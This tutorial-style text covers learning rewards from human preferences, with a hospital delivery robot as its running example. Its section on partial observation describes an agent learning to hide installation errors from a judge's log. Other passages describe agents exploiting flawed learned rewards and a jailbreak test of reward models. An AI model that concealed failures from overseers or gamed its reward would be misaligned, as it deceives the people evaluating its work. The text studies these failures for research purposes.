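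| Source of bad answers | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | One person answers the same question differently, in no particular direction | Ask more often, and allow for errors in the fit |
| A moving standard | One person's answers shift in one direction during a session | Compare only clips judged close together, or model how the judge changes |
| Disagreement | Each person gives steady answers, but people differ | Record who answered, and fit a range of rewards |
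| Unseen facts | People agree, then change their answer when they see more | Show them more, or model what they believe |

Asking the same person a question twice helps distinguish mistakes from disagreement. If everyone wants route A but picks it only 80% of the time, each person gives the same answer twice with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2$, or 68%. If 80 people firmly want A and 20 firmly want B, everyone gives the same answer twice. Two different people agree about 68% of the time in both cases, so agreement between people can't distinguish the two cases.

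### How often people agree

Most published figures nevertheless measure agreement between people. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) reported that InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Agreement looks much worse in *SocialArena* (2026), which evaluates the social intelligence of language models. Three people gave each comparison one of four labels. All three agreed on 39% of the items, only two agreed on 53%, and all three differed on 8%, so any two of them agreed about 57% of the time.

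Most of the gap comes from the number of labels. People guessing at random would agree 25% of the time with four labels and 50% of the time with two. The labellers got about 45% of the way from chance to perfect agreement in 2022, if they were choosing between two options, and about 42% in 2026. The tasks also differ, so these figures are not evidence that labellers have become less reliable.

People agree more when a question has a definite answer. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three people compared lines of reasoning using four labels, and all three gave the same label on 70 of 100 items.

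Fewer studies ask the same person the same question twice. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot answers to their own questions, one of which used stored facts about them. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, the rate the hospital would see if everyone picked their settled favourite 80% of the time. Agreement was 74% when the first preference had been strong and 59% when it had been slight. Ten people is a small sample, but they were judging answers to their own questions, on which one might expect firm opinions.

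The researchers responded by testing their reward model only on strong preferences. That makes the test cleaner, but when the hospital fits its penalty, it should keep the pairs that people find nearly equal and ask about them more often, because those pairs show how many minutes a close pass is worth.

Some answers may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or made up a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. They would still keep some inconsistent answers. Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a reward model can reasonably learn. But the model shouldn't learn from someone who rates a routine greeting very differently each time, or whose choice depends on which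 response appears first.

Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent people from their data reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. The filter therefore matters a great deal, but these results don't show that the filtered verdicts are better. The inconsistent people's ratings were skewed in one direction, so removing them may also have removed a point of view.

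Consistency checks also miss labellers who interpret the same question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can answer sincerely and consistently from week to week. The remedy is to rewrite the question, because a separate reward for each labeller would treat a misunderstanding as a difference in values.

### A standard that moves

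Slips average out when they are as likely to go one way as the other. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider what happens when they aren't. If $s$ is the judge's state, such as rested or exhausted, the reward model learns from the average

$$\bar p(A \succ B) = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\sigma\big(r(A \mid s) - r(B \mid s)\big)\right].$$

Suppose rested staff judge the routes by their true gap of 3 points, so 95% of them choose A, while exhausted staff choose at random. If a third of the answers come from exhausted staff, the share choosing A is $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.95 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.5$, or 80%. The fitted penalty is then about 3.39 instead of 5, and asking more people in the same proportions doesn't correct it. If answers from the same shift are also correlated, the sample contains less information. With a correlation of 0.05 between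 any two answers, 100 answers provide about as much information as 17 independent ones.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose this as a hypothesis and describe how to test it, but they don't report measurements from any company's data. The hospital can test it with little effort by recording the time of each answer and repeating a few fixed comparisons throughout the day.

Live numerical scores have a similar problem, because trainers expect more as an agent improves. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) turns these scores into comparisons, which can help. Suppose that early in a session, a trainer gives an agent +0.1 for standing still and +0.4 for wandering in search of treasure. Later, the trainer gives −0.3 for wandering and +0.2 for heading straight to the treasure. A model fitted to the scores gives wandering its average, +0.05, which ranks it below standing still. Comparing only scores given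 close together correctly ranks wandering above standing still and heading straight to the treasure above wandering.

Ji and Chen reused data from an earlier study, GUIDE, in which 50 people watched agents learn and continuously rated them from −1 to 1. The agents saw only images of their surroundings and played Bowling, Find Treasure, and one-against-one hide and seek. People gave feedback for 5 minutes in Bowling and 10 minutes in each of the other tasks. The agents then kept training without them, for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 in the other tasks, using a reward model fitted to the feedback. GUIDE's own reward model predicted the ratings directly.

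Pref-GUIDE has two versions. The individual version fits one reward model per person:

1. Take ten consecutive scored clips, covering five seconds, and form all 45 possible pairs.
2. Label the higher-scoring clip in each pair as preferred. If the scores differ by less than 5% of the whole range, record a tie.
3. Move the window along, repeat, and fit a Bradley-Terry reward model to all the pairs.

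The voting version then has all 50 reward models score each pair of clips. It averages their votes into a label between 0 and 1, so a narrow majority counts for less than a unanimous one, and trains a new reward model on those labels.

The researchers reported results separately for the 15 people with the best scores on cognitive tests, whose guidance had produced better agents in the earlier study.

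| Version | Best 15 people | All 50 people |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Beat GUIDE on all three tasks | Fell slightly below GUIDE on Find Treasure |
| Voting | Best on all three tasks | Best on all three tasks |

On Find Treasure and hide and seek, voting also beat a detailed reward that experts wrote by hand. Ji and Chen present these results as learning curves without summary numbers, so the gains are hard to quantify. On Bowling, however, a single reward model trained on everyone's pooled comparisons did better than voting.

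The evidence that a judge's standard changes over time is less direct. Ji and Chen show that the same person gave nearly identical clips very different scores at different times, but random slips could also produce this. However, removing the five-second window made the agents worse, which fits a changing standard better, since random slips would affect neighbouring scores too. The method can't help when a judge's standard changes within seconds, and it provides little information about how two behaviours compare if they never occur close together.

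Ignoring how a judge changes is safe, but it wastes information. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) model people who are still learning what their actions do, and infer their preferences from how their behaviour changes. They studied only simulated demonstrators who act for themselves, not judges who compare clips.

In the simplest example, action A yields an apple and action B a banana, except that with probability $\epsilon$ the fruits are swapped. Someone who already knows the odds reveals a preference by choosing, unless $\epsilon$ is 0.5, when the choice of action makes no difference. A learner's first choice reveals nothing, because the learner has no experience to go on. But if the learner tries A and gets an apple, then repeating A suggests they like apples, and switching to B suggests they like bananas. This works for any $\epsilon$,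 because the learner is reacting to the fruit they received.

The same behaviour misleads an observer who assumes that the person already knows everything. A new porter at the hospital might send the robot along route B because nobody has told him that the corridor fills up at nine. An observer who models him as an expert would conclude that close passes don't bother him, while one who models him as a learner would wait to see what he does after the first close pass. If he then quickly switches to route A, that is strong evidence that close passes do bother him.

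Giles and Chan tested how well an observer infers a reward when it is wrong about whether the demonstrator is learning. They used a 5-by-5 grid world with 25 possible reward functions, so the true one started with a 4% probability. After 181 demonstrations by a learner, an observer that assumed a fixed demonstrator still gave the true reward a probability barely above 4%. Treating a fixed demonstrator as a learner was about as bad. Mistakes about the details of the learning process mattered less. In one case, the true reward's probability reached at least 20% under most of the learning models the observer might have assumed.

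Learners could be more informative than fixed demonstrators when actions were noisy, but when people chose more reliably, fixed demonstrators revealed more about their rewards in the grid world. Letting people practise before recording their answers would help most projects, because inference from a learner improved as the learner's behaviour settled.

### One reward for people who disagree

Suppose the staff are consistent and well informed but want different things. Sixty per cent wait on the ward for medicine and don't mind close passes. The other 40% walk with a stick, and a close pass subtracts 12 points for them. Route A scores −6 for everyone. Route B scores −4 for the first group and −16 for the second.

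If everyone answers sincerely and without mistakes, 60% choose B. The Bradley-Terry model then fits a gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41, in B's favour, which corresponds to a penalty of 1.59 points per close pass. Nobody holds that view, and it is far below the average penalty of 4.8, under which A would be better. The robot takes route B on every trip because the comparisons record that the second group prefers A, but not how strongly.

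*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input. Here, the hidden context is whether the person walks with a stick. The paper's own example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. Training on their feedback therefore makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which helps the majority slightly but harms poorer students badly.

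They prove that, with enough comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a reward model that can give each option its own score ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives. Adding route C, which takes 7 minutes with no close passes, gives these results:

| Route | Share preferring it to the first alternative | Share preferring it to the second alternative | Average |
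|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% (over B) | 100% (over C) | 70% |
| B | 60% (over A) | 60% (over C) | 60% |
| C | 0% (over A) | 40% (over B) | 20% |

Now route A wins, although nobody has changed their mind and 60% of people still prefer B to A. Asking about a route that the robot will never use has reversed the outcome. It also lets people change the result by answering strategically. If the 60% falsely say that they prefer C to A, A's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and B wins again with 60%. Anyone who designs the questions should therefore treat choosing the options as part of specifying the reward.

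A better fitting method can't fully solve this, because Siththaranjan and colleagues show that comparisons alone can't always recover average utility, even with unlimited data. They also show that, under mild conditions, the fitted reward does rank options by average utility if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. Ordinary slips often do this, but the penalty in the hospital example doesn't, because it affects only route B.

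Their alternative, distributional preference learning, fits a range of rewards to each option instead of a single number. In one version, option $a$ has a mean $\mu_a$ and a spread $\sigma_a$, and the loss for an answer that prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$-\log \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version gives each option a probability for each of several reward levels. With the hospital's three routes, that version can reproduce the answers only by splitting route B's reward, with 60% of it above the other routes and 40% below. It correctly identifies B as the route people disagree about. It can't tell how far below the 40% lies, who those people are, or whether they disagree or merely slip, so the hospital would still need to repeat questions and talk to people.

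Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Labellers had picked the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on the combined data without specifying which instruction applied to each comparison. They measured hidden context by $r^2$, the share of variation in reward that the responses explain. With the mean-and-spread version, $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. A drop like this is a warning that a dataset mixes several standards.

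They also tested each reward model on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. The cautious model in the last row scored each response by the lowest 1% of its fitted range.

| Reward model | Jailbreaks where it preferred the harmful response | Accuracy at predicting the more helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
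| Harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Combined data, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Combined data, several reward levels | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, used cautiously | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The benefit came from the caution, since fitting a range without it made jailbreaks more successful. In the hospital, caution would keep the robot off route B because some people's reward for it is very low. This gives a minority nearly a veto, which is sensible where the harm is physical, but in matters of taste the robot would avoid anything that anyone dislikes.

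### When the judge can't see what happened

Evaluators can agree and still be wrong if they have all seen the same incomplete record. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes an agent that installs software while a person judges its work from a log. The agent has to install a driver for an Nvidia graphics chip and then CUDA, a package that lets programs compute on the chip. It can add an instruction to the CUDA command to discard error messages. If the CUDA installation then fails, the log mentions only the driver, as it would if the agent had never tried to install CUDA.

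Training can favour hiding errors if the judge mistakes hidden failures for not trying. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the installation works half the time. A success is worth 6 points, a visible failure −5, not trying 0, and a hidden failure −6, because the user carries on without knowing about it. An honest attempt averages 0.5 points and an attempt with errors hidden averages 0, so honesty is better. But a judge who sees nothing about CUDA in the log thinks there is only a 10% chance of a hidden failure and a 90% chance that the agent didn't try, and so values the log at −0.6. Hiding errors then appears to average $0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times (-0.6) = 2.7$ points, more than the 0.5 for honesty, so training favours it. Hiding looks better unless the judge believes that more than five in six such logs conceal a failure.

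For a run of behaviour $\tau$ with true return $G(\tau)$, let $o$ be what the judge sees of it, and let $B(\tau' \mid o)$ be the probability that the judge then gives to each possible run $\tau'$. Standard RLHF learns the return that the judge expects,

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\tau) = \sum_{\tau'} B(\tau' \mid o)\,G(\tau').$$

The judge overestimates a run by $\max(0, G_{\text{obs}} - G)$ and underestimates it by $\max(0, G - G_{\text{obs}})$. Lang and colleagues use these amounts, averaged over a policy's behaviour, to define two failures relative to a truly optimal policy:

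- **Deceptive inflation** means that the judge overestimates the policy by more on average, and that the policy also looks better to the judge. Hiding errors qualifies, since the average overestimate rises from 0 to 2.7 points and the apparent return from 0.5 to 2.7.
- **Overjustification** means that the judge underestimates the policy by less, but that its true return is lower. The agent has given up something of value to make a good impression.

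In one example of overjustification, an agent installs NumPy, a package for numerical computing that prints nothing when installation succeeds. A suspicious judge takes the lack of output to mean that the agent skipped the job. The agent learns to print a long, detailed log to prove it did the work, although the user would rather not have the clutter.

Lang and colleagues prove that if each state always produces the same observation, and the policy that looks best to the judge isn't truly optimal, then that policy must show at least one of these failures compared with a truly optimal policy that doesn't look best to the judge. The result also covers DPO, because leaving out the separate reward model doesn't let the judge see any more.

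A designer who knows the judge's beliefs can do better by fitting the reward to what the judge thought had happened. Even then, some rewards may be impossible to tell apart. In the installation example, the judge values the log without CUDA at $0.1h + 0.9k$, where $h$ is the reward for a hidden failure and $k$ the reward for not trying. The true values, $h = -6$ and $k = 0$, give −0.6, but so do $h = 3$ and $k = -1$, so no number of comparisons between logs can distinguish the two pairs. The second pair would make hiding a failure better than not trying.

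Perfect feedback from a judge whose beliefs are known generally determines the return function up to a constant plus what Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity, the set of changes to the return that don't affect what the judge expects from any observation. The ambiguity remains in their CUDA example but disappears in their NumPy example, where the feedback reveals the whole return function. When there is no ambiguity, small errors about the judge's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return.

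The researchers tested this correction in four simulated cases with known beliefs. The corrected method found the best policy in three of them, and standard RLHF found it in none. The researchers attribute one of the three successes to luck because their theory predicted that some ambiguity would remain. Real judges' beliefs are harder to model, since nobody forms a probability for every possible state of a computer. Improving what judges can observe is therefore usually wiser than modelling their beliefs. The hospital could show judges complete recordings for a sample of trips and check whether their answers change.

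### Preferences and mistakes

Every remedy so far relies on some idea of what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer can't infer this from behaviour alone. They model a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the policy, $\pi = p(R)$, and must infer both $R$ and $p$ from it.

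Many combinations of preferences and ways of choosing fit any behaviour perfectly. A nurse who always sends the robot by route A, which avoids close passes, may dislike close passes and choose well, love them and reliably choose the worst option, or have no preferences and follow a fixed habit. Watching her in more situations doesn't help, because each explanation can account for whatever she does next.

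Most reward learning models the probability of choosing A over B as $\sigma(\beta(R(A) - R(B)))$. Reversing the signs of both $\beta$ and $R$ leaves every prediction unchanged, so the choice data can't determine which signs are correct. Designers therefore add the largely uncontroversial assumption that $\beta$ is positive, which means that people tend to choose what they want.

When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help in choosing between pairs of planner and reward either. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the sensible one. The pair in which the person acts from fixed habit and wants nothing is close to the simplest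 possible, whereas a sensible account of a person has to include details such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways the price they will pay for chocolate.

One objection is that the same argument would make simplicity useless in physics. A physicist could explain the history of the universe with empty initial conditions and a single law that lists everything that happens, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless there. The objection gives some reason to doubt that sensible accounts of people are unusually complex, a claim that Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments and call a conjecture. A complicated account could still be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour. But the reversed pair would still be as simple as the sensible one. This matters more here than in physics, because two theories that make the same predictions are equally useful for prediction,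 whereas an agent that pursues the reversed reward does the opposite of what people want.

Armstrong and Mindermann think an agent may still be able to learn people's preferences. People routinely judge what others want and where those others go wrong, and these judgements often agree, so people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and propose looking for a small set from which an agent could learn the rest.

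Designers already make such assumptions, usually without stating them. For example, they may assume that the rested staff's answers show what the hospital wants and that the exhausted staff's answers are errors. This is probably right if exhausted people miss what happens in the clips. But if they have noticed that patients are waiting in pain for medicine at four in the morning, their indifference to a close pass may be the better judgement, and the hospital has to decide with them whether it is.

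## Testing whether a learned reward survives a changed environment

Suppose the hospital's reward model correctly predicts 97% of held-out comparisons, which are answers that its designers kept out of training, and the hospital now wants to use the same reward for a robot in a new building. The 97% is weak evidence that this will work, because the held-out clips, like the training clips, come from the old building. If the model relies on something that was true only there, testing it on either set of clips won't reveal the mistake.

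A written reward usually fails in a new building because it leaves something out. A learned reward can also fail by rewarding extra things, such as situations that merely led to good results in the old building or details that happened to accompany good behaviour there.

### Mistaking value for reward

People comparing two clips often think about what will happen after the clips end. A nurse may prefer a clip that ends with the robot at the lift, because the lift goes to the ward. Waiting at a lift is worth nothing in itself, so the nurse is judging value rather than reward. The reward model learns only from the nurse's choice, so it raises the reward for being at the lift.

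Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how much damage this can do. They assume that a judge scores a clip passing through states $s_0, \dots, s_T$ by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t) + V(s_T),$$

which is the reward during the clip plus the value of the state where it ends. The judge's choices then follow the Bradley-Terry model with these scores. Standard fitting leaves out $V(s_T)$, so the fitted reward has to absorb it. If each clip shows a single step and both clips start in the same state, the judge is really comparing only the values of the two end states. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data of this kind, linking all the states, the fitted reward equals the value function plus a constant. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

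Their main example has three states:

- In the common state the reward is 0. The action "move" takes the agent to the intermediate state with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise leaves it where it is.
- In the intermediate state the reward is −1, and "move" always leads to the goal.
- At the goal the reward is $M$, and the agent always returns to the common state on the next step.

In the first two states the agent can also choose "stay". Take $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/100$. An agent that always moves spends 100 steps on average in the common state, then one step in each of the others. A round averages 102 steps and earns $-1 + 20 = 19$, or about 0.19 per step. Staying in the common state earns 0 per step, and staying in the intermediate state earns −1, the worst possible average. The agent should therefore always move.

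Suppose a proxy reward gives $b$ in the intermediate state and matches the true reward elsewhere. Under the proxy, always moving earns an average of $(20 + b)/102$ per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns $b$. Staying is better once $b$ exceeds $20/101$, or about 0.198. Raising the intermediate state's reward from −1 to 0.2 adds only 1.2, compared with 20 for the goal, but it makes the agent stay in the intermediate state permanently, with a true reward of −1 per step.

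A small share of value produces a bonus of this size. The table measures value relative to the common state.

| State | True reward | Value | 90% reward, 10% value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 18.6 | 0.96 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.8 | 19.98 |

Under the mixture, staying in the intermediate state earns 0.96 per step and always moving earns about 0.21. Even a 6.2% share of value would be enough to make the agent stay.

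Rewarding the agent for reaching promising states fails to guide it to the goal here, because it can collect the reward for the intermediate state on every step but can reach the goal only about once in 102 steps. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the real goal is hard to revisit and a step towards it is easy to repeat but earns no true reward. They cite the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to use a ladder to get a key. In 2018, an agent trained on a learned reward stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Their theorem about slight mixing covers only the three-state example, and they don't expect real reward models to be exact mixtures of reward and value, but the agent on the ladder suggests that a rough mixture can cause the same problem.

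The example also implies that a reward containing value should go out of date when the environment changes, even if people's wishes stay the same, because value depends on how the environment behaves. Marklund and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. Suppose the average wait in the common state was only 10 steps when people gave their answers. A reward model with a 12% share of value would give about 1 in the intermediate state and 19.8 at the goal. Always moving would average about 1.7 per step, more than staying, so the agent would behave perfectly. If the wait later grew to 100 steps, always moving would average only about 0.2, and the same reward would make the agent stay.

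The hospital would have this problem if it moved the ward to the ground floor. The robot would still collect reward for waiting beside the lift, even though the lift would no longer lead anywhere useful. If judges do score clips as Marklund and colleagues assume, comparing clips that end in the same state, such as two complete deliveries to the same bed, should help because the value of that state cancels out.

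### Relying on accidental features

A reward model can also learn to reward a feature that only correlates with good behaviour in the training clips. Tien, He and colleagues studied this with simulated robot arms in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They made clips of varying quality by adding randomness to an expert agent's actions, and a program compared the clips using the true reward. They trained each reward model on 52,326 comparisons and tested it on 1,770 comparisons between held-out clips.

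| Task | Held-out accuracy | Success after training on the learned reward | Success after training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The reward models scored the agents in the third column higher than those in the last column. Reinforcement learning had therefore successfully optimized the learned reward, and the problem was the reward itself.

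In the feeding task, nearly all the clips showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face. The reward model learned to favour a lower signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of a shorter distance. If 10 cm in front of the mouth counts as +10, then 10 cm behind it counts as −10. The two rules agree when the spoon is in front of the mouth, but under the signed rule the best place for the spoon is behind the person's head, and the agent moved it there. In the reaching task, high speed was weakly correlated with high reward, so the agent folded its arm and spun.

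Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching agent. It didn't help the feeding agent, because its reward model misused a relevant input. Leaving out relevant inputs did more harm than including irrelevant ones. When the reward model had no information about what happened to the food, the feeding agent's success rate fell from 97% to 4%, although an agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without that information.

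On a simulated running task, however, the reward model trained on the most comparisons did rank a good agent above a poor one. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends mainly on forward speed.

In these experiments the environment never changed, and the agents' own training exposed the errors. Changing the environment can also show whether a learned reward relies on an accidental feature or the real one. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) demonstrates this in a small grid world. A goal block appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner, and the agent earns 1 for covering it and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained a reward model directly on the true rewards from an expert's play, which should be easier than learning from human comparisons. The model takes in one image from before each step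 and one from after.

The correct rule is to check whether the agent now covers a block that was visible before the step. The reward model had learned something simpler. If it sees a goal block after the step, it gives 0, and otherwise it gives 1. The two rules agree in training because the agent hides the only block by standing on it. Michaud and colleagues suspected this from a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the output, and then confirmed it with images they had made by hand:

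| Image | Correct reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal block anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goal blocks, with the agent on one | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goal blocks added | 1 | A large negative number |

*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) describes the same weakness in robots. In one example, a person shows a robot how to keep a coffee cup away from a laptop, and the robot learns to avoid laptops when it should learn to keep liquids away from anything water could damage. The paper distinguishes this from a second failure, in which the reward is right for familiar objects but arbitrary for new ones.

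One remedy leaves the reward unchanged. A language model guesses the person's intent from the demonstrations, then matches each new object to a training object that plays the same role. If the intent is to pack art supplies, the model matches modelling clay, but not a toothbrush, to a paintbrush. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 unseen objects, this method predicted people's preferred behaviour better than matching objects by appearance or name. It beat the next best method by about 7% on the two simpler tasks and 20% on the others. The method needs accurate verbal descriptions of the objects, and it cannot abstain when its guess about the intent is uncertain.

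### Why shaped rewards transfer badly

Some bonuses in a learned reward are harmless until the environment changes. One is the potential-based shaping bonus described earlier, $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. Because it doesn't change the best policy, watching an expert in one environment can't reveal whether a learned reward includes it.

The trouble comes from reward models that see only the current state and action. According to Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, such a model can contain the bonus only by implicitly predicting the next state. If $T(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ led to in the training environment, the learned reward is

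$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\Phi(T(s,a)) - \Phi(s).$$

When the environment's dynamics (how actions lead to new states) change, the prediction $T(s,a)$ is wrong and the bonus no longer matches what happens.

At night the corridors are empty, and the delivery robot's true rewards are −6 for route A and −4 for route B. Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and $\Phi$ is 0 at the pharmacy and 10 at the ward. Both routes end at the ward, so each earns a bonus of 10. The shaped rewards are then +4 and +6, and B is still ahead by 2. Then builders put up a wall, and route B now loops back to the pharmacy. A bonus based on where the robot actually ends up would be 0, giving −4 for a lap. The learned reward still gives +6, so the robot keeps circling route B and delivers nothing.

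Luo and colleagues try to prevent this by removing information about the next state from what the reward model sees. Another approach is to learn the reward in several environments, because a bonus that fits one set of dynamics usually won't fit another. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 100 demonstrations from a simulated expert, spread over up to ten environments that shared one true reward. They then trained a policy on the learned reward in each of 1,000 new environments and recorded the largest loss of true reward, multiplied by 100 in this table:

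| Source of the 100 demonstrations | Ten about equally different environments | Ten unevenly different environments |
|---|---|---|
| One environment, learning a reward | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| One environment, copying the expert's actions | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| All ten in turn, learning a reward | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| The most informative ones, learning a reward | 2.9 | 12.6 |

A reward learned in one environment did worse than copying the expert's actions, although transfer is supposed to be the advantage of learning a reward. When the environments differed about equally, using all ten removed most of the loss and choosing among them added little, but the choice mattered much more when some environments were nearly redundant.

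In a separate test with mazes, the method often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. An expert who can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that the other squares are all equally rewarding. In an ordinary maze, the expert heads for squares near a goal whether they are rewarding or merely on the way, so a blocked maze helps to separate reward from value. The hospital could try something similar by telling staff that the lift is out of order and asking whether they still prefer clips that end beside it.

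Villin and colleagues also prove that if no training environment provides information about some part of the reward, more demonstrations won't help, and the error remains wherever that part matters. Their experiments used small environments and an expert who behaves as the theory assumes. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025) reports a similar benefit for learning from comparisons. Its method generates new environments for the comparisons, and the resulting rewards worked better in unfamiliar grid worlds and street maps than those from earlier methods. *CRED* (2026), which describes the same approach, explains that a fixed environment limits which behaviour people can see and therefore judge.

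### What held-out accuracy is worth

Tien and colleagues found that reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out answers could produce worse agents than models with 98.5%. Studies from 2026 support their warning and make it more precise.

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), some reward models predicted people's preferences markedly better than others, but all of them produced agents of similar quality across 12 standard control tasks. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compared reward models by how much they improved language models. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public test set, correlated negatively with improvement, while accuracy on examples from the language model's own training set predicted improvement much better. The usefulness of accuracy depends heavily on where it is measured, so the hospital should collect its test comparisons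 in the new building and include clips of the robot it has just trained.

The choice of test cases can also change which reward model looks best. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) compared ten reward models on the cases where they disagreed most. The ranking differed substantially from the one on standard benchmarks. Focusing on disagreements uses people's time efficiently, because cases where all the models agree don't help to choose between them. However, this method misses mistakes that all the models share.

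Adding training data doesn't guarantee that a reward model will resist exploitation either. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes an attempt to fix a reward model for a clinical task by adding about 15,000 comparisons, built from known exploits, to the original 30,000 or so. Held-out accuracy stayed about the same, and a language model trained on the new reward still learned to exploit it, mostly in new ways.

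### Training a fresh agent on the frozen reward

A more demanding test is to stop updating the reward model and train a new agent on it from scratch. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues call this relearning in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). The new agent trains only on the final version of the reward, whereas the original agent trained on a reward that kept changing as new comparisons came in, so its good behaviour may depend on earlier versions.

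McKinney and colleagues tried this on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, using 2,000 comparisons generated from the true reward. They varied how much the original agent practised while the reward model was learning, up to 8 million steps. More practice made the original agent better but the fresh agents worse. With 8 million steps, the compared clips showed mostly good running, so the reward model had little evidence about how to get from flailing to running. They suggest this is why the fresh agents did worse, but don't test it separately. Luo and colleagues describe a similar problem in learning from demonstrations, where a reward model trained for a long time to distinguish good agents from experts can lose its ability to score beginners.

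In a second experiment, the agent earned reward by staying in one of two rooms in a grid world. The original agent rarely left the rewarding room, so the reward model's scores for the other room were largely arbitrary, and some were very high. With a single reward model, many fresh agents pursued those high scores and earned almost no real reward. With the average of five reward models, every fresh agent did at least as well as the original, because averaging lowered the mistakenly high scores. Both environments are simple, and McKinney and colleagues caution that averaging may not work as well on larger problems.

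*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports similarly mixed results, though its experiment continued training an existing agent instead of starting with a new one. Training on a frozen reward model worked when the model already captured the true reward. In a task called Absent Supervisor, the model didn't capture the true reward, so the agent exploited the learned reward and its performance collapsed. In another task, one run's predicted return rose far above any return the agent could have earned. Such a rise is a useful warning sign when designers know the highest possible true return.

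A new agent may also fail because reinforcement learning didn't work. To check, the designers can use the reward model to score the new agent and one that performs well. If the new agent scores higher, as in Tien and colleagues' experiments, the reward is wrong. If it scores lower, it may just need more training.

If the fresh agent succeeds, the final reward alone is enough to train the behaviour in that environment, at least with that training method. It may not be enough in another environment. In the three-state example, a fresh agent trained on the same reward would pass with an average wait of 10 steps but fail with an average wait of 100. The hospital should therefore repeat the test in a simulation of the new building.

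### Changing one thing at a time

If the new building differs from the old one in twenty ways, a failure there won't show which difference caused it. It is more informative to change one thing and see how the reward model's scores respond. The designers should write down beforehand what ought to happen:

- Repainting the floor shouldn't affect the score of a delivery.
- Replacing the medicine with an empty box should lower it.
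- Making the lift slower shouldn't change the reward for standing next to it.

Michaud and colleagues tested learned reward models for two Atari games by hiding the score display. The Breakout model gave the same outputs as before. The Seaquest model's outputs became much noisier because it had learned to detect changes in the displayed score. Breakout updates its display one step after the reward, so its model couldn't use that shortcut.

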